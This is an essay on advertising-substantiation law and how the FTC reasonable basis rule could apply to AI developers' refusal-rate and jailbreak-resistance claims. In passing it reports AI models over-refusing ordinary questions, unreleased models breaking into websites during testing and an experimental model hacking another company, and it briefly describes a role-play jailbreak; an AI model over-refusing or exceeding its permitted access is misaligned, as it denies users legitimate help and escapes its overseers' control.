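# What evidence should count as substantiation for claims that an AI model is safe

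## The reasonable basis rule and the safety figures developers publish

Advertising substantiation is the evidence a company has for a claim about its product. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, requires a company to have this evidence before it makes an objective claim, meaning one that facts can show to be true or false. The FTC calls the required level of evidence a "reasonable basis". The rule developed around ordinary consumer goods such as sunburn cream and painkillers.

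AI developers now publish objective claims about safety. In launch posts and the technical documents that accompany a new model, they report how often the model declines harmful requests and how hard it is to trick. They have no method of backing these claims that is as settled as the clinical trial is for drug makers, so it remains an open question what evidence should count as substantiation when a developer says its model is safe.

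### Pfizer and the sunburn cream

The reasonable basis rule dates from a 1972 FTC decision about Un-Burn, a non-prescription sunburn product that Pfizer sold. Radio and television advertisements claimed that Un-Burn "actually anesthetizes nerves" and relieves pain fast. In July 1970 the FTC issued a complaint with two charges, neither of which depended on the claims being false. The first was that the advertisements were deceptive because they implied that Pfizer had run adequate and well-controlled scientific tests. The second was that making such claims without those tests was unfair.

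*Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation?* (Shaheen, Mudge and Russell, 2011) reprints the FTC opinion. The commissioners rejected the deception charge because the advertisements did not suggest that the product had been scientifically tested. They accepted the unfairness charge in a looser form. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the commissioners held that making an affirmative product claim without a reasonable basis is unfair. Their argument was mostly economic. A buyer cannot sensibly test a cheap or complicated product, while the maker has the equipment and know-how. A buyer who relies on an unsupported claim takes a risk that the seller created and could have removed at little cost. Competitors suffer too, because the claim may take sales from them.

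On this reasoning, a seller cannot defend a claim by showing later that it was true. After the complaint, Pfizer arranged a controlled test of Un-Burn on people, and the hearing examiner thought it showed that the product probably worked. The commissioners refused to count it as a defence, because neither Pfizer nor the buyer had grounds for believing the claim at the time of sale. They also noted that the test compared Un-Burn with a placebo, so even a good result would have supported a weaker claim than the advertised one, that it "stops" sunburn pain. Pfizer's earlier tests covered safety, germ-killing and injections into guinea pigs, none of which could show that a product rubbed on human skin numbs the nerves.

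The commissioners announced the reasonable basis rule but dismissed the complaint against Pfizer. The FTC's lawyers had based their case on the argument that only well-controlled tests would be enough. The commissioners thought that medical literature might sometimes be enough, and perhaps clinical experience too, since dermatologists had used the active ingredients for 50 to 70 years. The lawyers had not shown that Pfizer was unreasonable to rely on those sources. The commissioners added that a written report, made in good faith before marketing and clear about the evidence for each claim, would have gone "a considerable distance" towards proving a reasonable basis. They also doubted whether evidence about separate ingredients carries over to the finished product in all the conditions in which people use it.

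Cas Hobbs, an adviser to the FTC's chairman who helped draft the FTC's Pfizer opinion, recalls that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases. That is true in the sense that companies must keep evidence for their claims on file. But in the Pfizer case itself, the FTC's lawyers still had to prove that the company lacked a reasonable basis, and they lost because they failed to prove it.

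*The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, an early critique published as a note in the Duke Law Journal in 1973, argued that Congress had never expected the legality of an advertisement to depend on anything except its truth. It quoted Senator Wheeler, who helped write the 1938 amendment that extended the FTC's powers to protect consumers. Wheeler had assured colleagues that the law would not stop sellers from voicing exaggerated opinions of their own goods. The note also argued that the test was hard to apply, because an advertiser could weigh every factor conscientiously and the FTC could still reach the opposite result from the same factors. This second objection has held up better than the first, because the FTC soon gave the rule a different legal basis.

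### From unfairness to deception

The FTC (1983), in a policy statement on deception, described a deceptive practice as one that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, on a point that is material, or likely to affect the consumer's choice. The agency presumes that express claims are material, and it treats claims that significantly involve health or safety the same way. It added in a note that advertising without a reasonable basis is deceptive as well as unfair. The FTC (1984) then gave the reasoning in its policy statement on advertising substantiation, which put the rule into its present form:

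1. A company that makes an objective claim also represents, openly or by implication, that it has a reasonable basis for the claim.
2. Consumers rely on that second message. They would be less likely to act on the claim if they knew that the company had no good reason to believe it.
3. A company without a reasonable basis has therefore misled them on a material point, whether or not the product performs.

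This goes a long way towards meeting the objection about truth. There is a false statement after all, and it concerns the company's evidence.

A false claim is different from an unsubstantiated one. If a developer announces, without running any test, that its model declines 99 of every 100 harmful requests, and a later measurement confirms the figure, the claim was true but unsubstantiated. Another developer might publish the same figure after careful testing, only for a larger study to find that the model declines 90. That claim had support but was false. The date of the evidence does not matter in a case about falsity, but it does in a case about substantiation, because the company must "possess and rely upon" its evidence before it publishes.

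How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. Where an advertisement neither states nor implies a particular kind of proof, and nothing else shows what consumers expect, the FTC weighs six factors:

- what type of claim it is
- what kind of product it concerns
- what follows if the claim is false
- what consumers gain if the claim is true
- how much it would cost to gather the evidence
- how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable

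The Pfizer opinion listed five factors, including how much consumers rely on the claim. The later list includes the benefits of a truthful claim, so it accounts for the harm of demanding too much evidence as well as too little. The factors' implications for a statement about AI safety need separate analysis.

Shaheen and colleagues explain that for health and safety claims, the FTC has defined a reasonable basis as "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This is essentially evidence that qualified people produced and evaluated objectively, using procedures their profession accepts as accurate. Whether evidence meets this definition depends largely on expert judgment, and experts disagree. In 2009 a federal court refused to find that Lane Labs, a supplement maker, had broken an earlier FTC order, because credible experts merely differed about its studies. An appeals court sent the case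 back in 2010 for a closer look at each claim. After the 2009 loss, the FTC began to write exact requirements into some orders, such as two controlled human studies of the product or of an essentially equivalent one.

### Establishment claims and implied claims

Some advertisements describe their own support with phrases such as "tests prove" or "studies show". Lawyers call these establishment claims. *Thompson Medical Co., Inc. v. F.T.C* (D.C. Circuit, 1986), a case about the arthritis pain cream Aspercreme, repeated the FTC's traditional rule that a company making an establishment claim must have the level of proof it advertises. If the company mentions proof without saying what kind, the FTC decides what is needed, and in drug cases it has usually asked for two well-controlled clinical tests. A claim that a product works, with no mention of proof, falls under the more flexible factors.

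Saying "tests show" sets a minimum for the evidence a company needs, but leaving the phrase out does not guarantee a lighter burden. The judges upheld an order that required Thompson to have two clinical studies before calling Aspercreme effective, whether or not it mentioned science.

The Aspercreme advertisements also made an implied claim, meaning one that a reasonable reader takes from a statement even though the words don't express it. In the television advertisements, an announcer held aspirin tablets, a tube of Aspercreme replaced them as she spoke, and she promised "the strong relief of aspirin right where you hurt". The cream contained no aspirin, and the FTC found that Thompson had falsely represented that it did.

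Companies need support for the claims their advertisements imply as well as those they state. The FTC has acknowledged that a firm is unlikely to have evidence for a claim it does not think its advertisement makes, but it expects firms to anticipate how reasonable people will read their advertisements. Under its deception policy, a company whose words convey two meanings to reasonable people is liable if one of them is false and misleading. The agency considers the whole advertisement, and accurate text lower down may not correct a misleading headline. It also considers the audience, so it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

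There are limits to what counts as deceptive. Selling Danish pastry baked in the United States, for example, does not deceive the public. The FTC also generally leaves alone honest opinions and "puffery", the obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously. But it rejected a puffery defense from a company that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent weight to other inflated claims in the same advertisement.

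### Evidence that arrives after the claim

A company that publishes a safety claim before testing it has already broken the rule. Later evidence can still affect what happens to the company, because the FTC named three situations in which it may choose to consider it.

The agency may consider evidence that emerges after a claim is made when deciding whether to bring a complaint, since proof that the claim is true often makes a case a poor use of its resources. It may also use later evidence to judge the evidence the company already had. A later study might show, for instance, that an apparent flaw in the original test made no practical difference, but the company cannot introduce entirely new substantiation this way. The agency may also consider later evidence when deciding whether an order is necessary and how broad to make it.

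The FTC wrote that a self-regulatory group's "imprimatur" would not automatically shield a firm from prosecution, and that a group's unfavourable finding would not automatically lead to action. The agency judges each case for itself. It normally asks for a company's evidence in private, by letter or by formal demand, so the substantiation rule primarily requires companies to hold evidence rather than publish it.

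### What a system card reports

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. One card from the AI company Anthropic is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of it on the forum LessWrong. Researchers and reviewers read these documents closely, and businesses choosing a model presumably read parts of them. Most ordinary users probably see the figures in a launch post or a news report instead.

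Anthropic made different kinds of safety claim in two of its 2026 cards. For Claude Opus 5, it summarised a measured rate, reporting high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it made a judgement about what attackers can do, writing that the evidence suggested that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

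The most common such rate is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. If testers send 200 requests for help with fraud and the model declines 190, the refusal rate is 95%. A grader, which can be a person or a model, decides which answers count as failures. If an answer opens with an apology but then supplies a fraudulent letter, a careless grader will mark it as a refusal.

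A model that refused every request would score perfectly on refusing harmful ones but would be useless, so developers also measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. The result depends heavily on which requests are tested. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that evaluators running a test called Agents' Last Exam found refusals on about 35% of tasks. These results do not contradict Anthropic's, because the testers asked about other subjects, but readers would get very different impressions of how often the model refuses depending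 on which results they saw.

A jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer that a model's safeguards should prevent. A user might ask for a forbidden recipe as dialogue for a play. Testers summarise the results of jailbreak tests as an attack success rate, but they use that term for two quantities. Suppose they try 10 jailbreaks on each of 10 harmful requests, and 5 of the 100 attempts work, each on a different request. The rate is 5% if they count attempts and 50% if they count requests. Neither number means much without a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill, time and number of attempts they have. The attacker might be a curious teenager with a free account and one evening, or a paid team of specialists with a month.

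A model's safeguards are its training to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and action against abusive accounts. The same model can be released with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, as *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains, but Fable also has classifiers, which are programs that screen requests. When the classifiers in the earlier Fable 5 flag a request as concerning cybersecurity, for example, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Testers choose whether to count this as a refusal, and Vals AI published scores both ways. Standing instructions also make a difference. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's own chat service, which gives the model safety instructions, than through the programming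 interface without them.

In a hypothetical example, a developer launches a model with the claim "Our model refuses 99% of harmful requests and is highly resistant to jailbreaks." The 99% comes from a test of 1,000 requests, made by writing 50 base requests in 20 wordings each, in which the grader counted 10 failures. The developer gives no figure for jailbreak resistance and has not said which attackers it has in mind.

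## How the rule has been applied to AI products, and whether it reaches system cards

The FTC does not appear to have brought a substantiation case over a refusal rate or a claim of jailbreak resistance. But the agency and the Texas attorney general have between them challenged four companies over comparable claims about how rarely a system made mistakes or how hard it was to fool. The products were a detector of AI-written text, a facial recognition system, a weapons scanner and a tool that summarises hospital records.

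### Four AI claims and the evidence behind them

Workado sells a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI program wrote a piece of text. The company advertised over 98% accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that Workado lacked competent and reliable evidence for that figure across such a wide range of text. The detector's model was trained only for academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, the detector was right about 53% of the time, little better than chance.

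The advertised claim covered every kind of text, so even a sound test on student essays would not have supported it. Workado had also told customers that it developed the detector with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, according to the FTC's August 2025 announcement of the final order.

IntelliVision made facial recognition software for home security systems. It claimed that the software had zero gender or racial bias, had been trained on millions of faces, and had anti-spoofing technology that no photo or video could trick. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company had no evidence for the bias claim and not enough for the anti-spoofing claim, and that the "millions of faces" were images of about 100,000 people plus variants the company generated from them. The anti-spoofing claim is the closest of these to a claim about jailbreaks, because in both cases the developer promises that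 deliberate attempts to fool the system will fail. Such a promise is very hard to support, because one successful attempt disproves it.

Evolv sold AI-powered scanners to schools and other venues and said they would detect weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops. The FTC sued in November 2024, alleging among other things that a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. A more sensitive scanner catches more knives but also produces more false alarms, much as a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. The settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting the scanners' performance and let some schools cancel their contracts.

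The fourth case arose under Texas law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarises patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system makes up. The state's attorney general announced a settlement in September 2024 after an investigation found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. The advertised rate depended heavily on which errors the company called severe. The case also shows that a state may step in even when the buyers are large organisations with their own experts.

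All four companies settled, and no court ruled on whether their evidence was good enough. In the FTC's *Decision and Order*, IntelliVision "neither admits nor denies" the allegations, which is the agency's usual wording. Evolv settled on similar terms. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and Workado's settlement resolved alleged violations that had not been proven.

The FTC's willingness to bring AI cases has changed since 2024. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, partly because it considered the order too burdensome, as Krawiec reports in *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. But that order concerned a feature that could write fake customer reviews, not a claim about performance. The commissioners approved the Workado order 3–0 under the current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had also voted for the IntelliVision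 settlement. The FTC seems to have kept pursuing cases about unsupported numbers after the change of administration.

### What the settlements require

A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but these orders are the closest thing to an official template for numerical claims about an AI system.

Under its order, Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness matters more for AI models than it did for sunburn cream, because a cream's formula can stay the same for years, while a developer may change a model's filters within weeks and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. The proposed order also required Workado to keep its evidence and to post a description of it on its product pages within one day of making a claim. The ordinary rule does not require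 publication.

IntelliVision's order is more specific about method. The company needs testing, which rules out relying on general reasoning about how the software ought to perform. The standard for that testing closely follows the FTC's definition of competent and reliable scientific evidence, including objective work by qualified people. IntelliVision must also document the tests in detail. The terms concern faces, but most of them carry over to a test of refusals or jailbreaks:

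| What IntelliVision must record | A counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| Dates and results of all tests | Every test run, including the disappointing ones |
| Method used | Instructions given to the model, settings and grading rules |
| Source and number of images, and of different people in them | Source and number of requests, and of distinct base requests |
| Techniques used to alter the images | Rewordings, translations and jailbreak techniques |
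| Whether the tests checked that a live person was present | Whether testers actively tried to defeat the safeguards |
| Any demographic and skin-tone information collected | Languages, subjects and types of user covered |
| Anything that qualifies or contradicts the results | Outside reports of jailbreaks, and failures found later |

The third row would be awkward for the developer that claims a 99% refusal rate, because its records would have to show 50 base requests as well as 1,000 test requests. IntelliVision must now similarly count different people as well as images.

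For five years after IntelliVision last makes a claim, it must keep the material it relied on and any test, study or complaint in its possession that calls the claim into question. A developer under the same terms could not run four jailbreak tests, publish the best result and delete the rest. IntelliVision may rely on outside testing, and if it cannot reasonably obtain all the testers' records, it must keep those it can get. The order lasts for at least 20 years. When the FTC announced the settlement, each violation of a final order could cost up to $51,744.

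Neither FTC order sets a minimum sample size or an acceptable margin of error. The agency leaves these to experts in the field, which works better for facial recognition than for jailbreak resistance, where experts have agreed on much less.

Texas took a different approach with Pieces. When the company advertises a measurement of its AI system's output, it must either clearly disclose what the measurement means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. The first option takes little effort and would improve many safety claims, because readers could at least see what the developer counted as a failure. But a company can clearly explain a poor method, so disclosure alone doesn't make a measurement good evidence.

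### Whether a system card counts as advertising

None of the four cases depended on claims in a system card. The companies made their claims in marketing, and a developer could argue that a long technical document is not marketing. The FTC Act covers practices "in or affecting commerce". The First Amendment allows the government to regulate commercial speech more strictly than other speech, so much depends on whether a card contains commercial speech.

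There is a good case for calling a system card commercial, because the developer publishes it when putting the model on the market, and it names the product and describes how it behaves. Businesses choosing a model may rely on the card because they cannot easily run the same tests themselves. The FTC's order against IntelliVision covers claims made in connection with the sale or distribution of its software as well as its advertising, so the FTC evidently looks beyond conventional advertisements. Developers also repeat figures from their cards in launch posts. Whether the card itself is commercial then matters much less, because the post promotes the product and the developer needs a reasonable basis for the figure anyway.

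The Supreme Court considered a similar mixture of information and promotion in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a case about pamphlets that a contraceptive maker mailed. The pamphlets referred to a specific product, the company had an economic motive for mailing them, and it conceded that they were advertisements. The Court said that none of these facts alone made the pamphlets commercial speech, but that together they did. A launch post has all three features. A system card refers to a specific product, and its developer usually has an economic motive for publishing it, but would probably dispute that it is an advertisement.

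#### The comments on the FTC's draft statement

Some of the fullest recent argument about what AI companies may say comes from comments on a draft the FTC issued on July 1, 2026. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warned that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. An executive order had directed the FTC to address the subject. The draft is therefore mainly about hidden aims, whereas the agency's earlier AI work mostly concerned claims about capabilities, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out.

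The FTC's comment period ended on July 31. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, then listed the agency as processing the responses. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. A final statement would describe the agency's enforcement policy but would not bind the courts.

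Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, criticised much of the draft but accepted its premise that AI products have no exemption from the FTC Act. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, wrote that ordinary deception analysis applies "without modification" when a company makes an express, falsifiable claim about what its AI can do and has no substantiation. A stated 99% refusal rate is a claim of this kind. Sayyed objected that the draft treated slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which make no such claim, as an industry-wide promise. He wanted the FTC to produce surveys or similar evidence before claiming that consumers read a promise into them.

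TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, favors tighter limits on the FTC. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that a model's answers are generally non-commercial speech, and that the FTC cannot police a company's promises of accuracy without judging the answers themselves. They compare AI services with encyclopedias, which long promised impartiality, and with Fox News, whose slogan "Fair and Balanced" the FTC declined to investigate in 2004. They think Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" raises the same problem.

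That argument is strong against broad promises of objectivity but much weaker against a refusal rate. An official must decide what balance is before checking whether a news channel is balanced, but can check a refusal rate by rerunning the test and counting. Someone still has to decide which requests are harmful and which answers are refusals, and people will disagree about borderline cases, but the developer already made those decisions when it calculated its figure. The official can hold the developer to its own definitions, provided they are not misleading.

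The case law that TechFreedom cites supports the same conclusion. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), the company was selling a book with a protocol for treating diabetes. The court declined to judge whether the medical advice was sound, but said it would have had to examine claims about effectiveness if the company had been selling a medical product. It still found two statements in the advertising actionable, including the claim that the protocol was "scientifically proven" to reverse diabetes in 28 days, when there was no evidence of any such testing. An AI developer sells the model whose refusals it measures, so it is in a weaker position than the seller of a book.

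*Agora* also suggests that the law can treat parts of a system card differently. The court accepted that commercial claims can be separated from the surrounding non-commercial speech. A chapter of researchers' speculation about a model's values would then keep full protection, while a sentence in the same card about how often the released product refuses harmful requests would need supporting evidence.

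Three groups that campaign for digital rights and open communications, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), also opposed the draft in joint comments to the FTC. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) explained in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The groups wanted the agency to return to its core work of protecting consumers. Checking whether a company has evidence for a product claim is a large part of that work, so one can accept their objection and still apply the substantiation rule to safety figures.

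#### Disclosures that the law requires

The law may require a developer to publish part of a system card's contents. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and allows them to do so in a system card.

This weakens one step of a deception case, the FTC's presumption that express claims are material. The FTC presumes this because companies do not normally promote things their customers don't care about. Szóka and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails when a company speaks under government compulsion or political pressure. They are right about the reasoning, but the separate presumption for health and safety claims does not depend on it, and the FTC can also prove directly that a claim matters to buyers. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, so a developer that adds a refusal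 rate for fraud does so by choice. Putting the required results in a launch post is also a choice.

#### Whether liability would discourage disclosure

The most practical objection is that companies would publish less, because what they publish can be used against them in court. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI acknowledged that unsafe inputs could lead the model to give advice on committing crimes. The state uses this admission as evidence that OpenAI had known of the danger for years. Company lawyers who read that passage may well want future reports to disclose less.

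The reasonable basis rule creates a narrower risk, because a developer that accurately reports a failure is unlikely to lack evidence for it. The greater risk is that developers will replace numbers with vague praise. A regulator is likely to demand evidence for "refuses 99% of harmful requests" but may dismiss "our most responsible model yet" as puffery. If it pursued only companies that published figures, it would push others towards slogans. It could reduce this effect by counting honestly stated limits and error margins in a developer's favour, and by scrutinising what vague safety language implies.

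Szóka and colleagues would leave more to the market, because users can ask several AI services the same question and compare the answers. Sayyed similarly notes that the FTC usually hesitates to act where people buy a cheap product often and can easily evaluate it. Ordinary users can judge whether a chatbot writes good emails, but not how well it resists a determined attacker, and the person harmed by a successful jailbreak may never have used the product.

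An order to publish evidence also raises a First Amendment problem. Sayyed explains that the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but may not make them adopt its side of a contested question. A rule like Workado's posting duty, under which a company describes its own tests, is clearly permitted, but a rule that forced a developer to call its own model unsafe probably would not be.

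On these arguments, the rule clearly applies to a safety figure in a launch post. It probably also applies to the same figure in a system card when the figure describes the product on sale, though no court appears to have decided this. It is least likely to apply to general research and to opinions about what future models might do. A developer gains little by relying on the uncertainty about system cards, since journalists and customers will repeat a prominent number wherever it first appeared.

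### Laws on false safety statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some safety statements whether or not they are advertising. It prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their published safety frameworks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

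The law has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere belief alone is not enough. This brings the law close to the FTC's rule, because it is hard to see how a precise claim about risk could be reasonable if the developer had no evidence for it when publishing it. The exception would help a developer that tested carefully but turned out to be wrong.

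SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, in terms of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through biological weapons or an AI system acting outside its developer's control. The law could cover a misleading statement about how well safeguards block help with a biological weapon, but a misleading refusal rate for fraud or harassment would generally be left to the FTC Act and ordinary state consumer law.

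New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it required. Because the ban covered only knowing violations, it protected careless developers more than California's exception does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended text takes effect in January 2027, and developers should check their claims against it, not the 2025 bill.

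British advertisers face a rule much like the American one. The UK's advertising code requires them to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them, and the Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulatory body, may treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices lets national courts and authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader supplies none or too little. The formal test in the EU is whether the claim is accurate, but a developer that could not produce evidence might lose there too.

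### The investigations of 2026

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks that their technology may pose to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The agency sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14. A spokesperson confirmed that it was gathering information about potential consumer protection violations but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

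The subpoenas' contents are less certain. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long. According to this person, the FTC wants marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and plans to make senior executives testify.

This could mean that the agency is comparing what the companies said about safety with what they knew. Requesting marketing materials and safeguard records together would suit that purpose, but it would also suit others. The subpoenas followed incidents in which unreleased models broke into websites during testing, and the FTC may care more about how the companies contained their models than about how they described them. The agency has not said that it is examining refusal rates or system cards, and it has not accused either company of making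 an unsubstantiated claim.

The states have gone further against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition was already investigating the company in June and that OpenAI said it was cooperating. In August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers after an experimental OpenAI model hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) included a demand for all materials on how OpenAI keeps its evaluations safe. That wording is about preventing harm during a test, so it would not necessarily cover records showing whether the test's result was reliable.

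Eight states filed separate consumer protection suits against OpenAI on October 14, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and that the company had deceived adults. OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arkansas, one of the eight, accuses the company of hiding safety risks and is seeking $10,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

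Florida's earlier complaint comes closest to the question of evidence. The state cites posts in which OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. It also alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week to launch a day before Google. Among the unfair practices, it lists selling a dangerous product without adequate safety testing, a charge that resembles the unfairness charge in the Pfizer case. Florida's allegations remain unproven, and they concern broad assurances of safety. A court that reached them would first have to decide what those assurances meant to parents.

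## Working out what a safety statement claims and how much evidence it needs

A developer cannot tell whether it has enough evidence for a safety statement until it knows what readers will take the statement to mean, which may be more than the developer intended. According to the D.C. Circuit's *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a case about pomegranate juice, the FTC considers an advertisement to make a claim if "at least a significant minority" of reasonable consumers would probably read it as making that claim. The FTC can establish this by reading the advertisement closely, surveying consumers or asking experts.

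### Firestone's safe tire

From December 1967 to May 1968, Firestone advertised "The Safe Tire". The company told buyers that they got a safe tire whatever they paid, and that it tested every new design beyond any driving condition they would meet. The FTC ruled against Firestone in 1972, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the ruling in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973).

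The FTC found that the advertisement implied that every tire was free of defects and that the tires were safe in all conditions of use. Firestone could not support either claim. It had agreed for the purposes of the case that even the best manufacturing and inspection could not guarantee a tire without defects, and any tire's safety depends on air pressure, load and wear. Both sides also agreed that Firestone had taken due care, but this did not help the company because the advertisement's claims were about the safety of the tires rather than the care taken in making them.

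Firestone argued that people would understand the slogan to mean that the company had done everything humanly possible. In Firestone's own survey, a large majority thought the advertisement meant something less than a guarantee of absolute safety. But 15.3% of the tire buyers in the sample thought it promised absolute safety or no defects at all, and the judges said they would find it hard to overturn the FTC's finding if the advertisement misled 15% of the public, or even 10%. The FTC's order banned the slogan and required Firestone to accompany any safety claim with a clear statement that safety depends on how people use the tire.

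The other claim in the case was much more precise. In magazine advertisements from January 1967 to September 1968, Firestone said its Super Sports Wide Oval tire would "stop 25% quicker". The company had compared two of its own tires on a single day in May 1966, with ten runs each at 15 miles per hour on wet, smooth concrete. On average, the standard tire stopped in 75.8 feet and the Wide Oval in 53.2 feet, 29.8% less. Chance cannot explain the gap, since the Wide Oval's worst run was 15 feet shorter than the standard tire's best.

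The FTC objected that Firestone had tested one surface and advertised a result for all roads, all weather and all regular tires. It did not dispute the measurements. The agency's expert seemed to accept that the Wide Oval would do even better on a dry surface in otherwise similar conditions, but not that any single surface could represent American roads. He had used five surfaces and about 65 sets of tires in his own work. The judges were "by no means sure" that the 25% claim was false, but Firestone lost because its evidence was too narrow.

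The precise figure also raised the standard of proof. Firestone denied implying that scientific tests supported its claim, but the judges thought that a percentage and a comparison reasonably suggested such tests. A percentage given without conditions sounds like a fixed property of the product. Firestone could have defended the narrower claim "stopped 29.8% sooner than our standard tire at 15 miles per hour on wet concrete".

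### Seven questions to ask about a safety statement

A developer can read its own safety statements the way the FTC read Firestone's. The answers below are for a hypothetical claim, "Our model refuses 99% of harmful requests and is highly resistant to jailbreaks." The developer's evidence is a test of 1,000 requests with 10 failures.

1. What does the sentence state outright? It makes separate claims about a refusal rate and about jailbreaks. The developer measured only refusals, and a model that declines a plain request for a phishing email may still write one for a user who disguises the request.
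2. What else will readers assume? Many will assume that failures are rare for every kind of request. But the developer wrote each of its 50 base requests in 20 wordings. If all 10 failures came from one base request, the model answered half of that request's wordings, and a user who wanted that particular answer would often need only a second try.
3. Which requests does it cover? "Harmful requests" has no stated limit, so it takes in every subject and language, and long conversations as well as single questions. Fifty base requests cannot cover all of that.
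4. Who is the attacker? The developer doesn't say, so readers will supply their own. A school may picture a bored pupil, while a bank pictures organised criminals.
5. Which version of the product does it describe? "Our model" could mean the chat app, the programming interface or the model without its filters. A similar problem arose when the FTC challenged two Chrysler advertisements that cited a magazine's mileage tests. The tests also showed that V8 versions of the advertised cars used more fuel than the rival Nova, as the D.C. Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1977) recounts.
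6. Does it make a comparison? It names no rival, but "highly" suggests that the model does better than most. A chart of competitors' scores next to the sentence would make the comparison plain.
7. Does it assert proof? It doesn't mention a test, but the 99% implies one, as Firestone's 25% did.

The developer can now look for broader evidence or write a narrower sentence. The narrower sentence might read: "In a test of our chat app in March, the model declined 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, which we made by writing 50 requests in 20 wordings each. We have not measured its resistance to jailbreaks." This is less impressive, but the developer already has the evidence for it.

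### Measurements, judgments and vague praise

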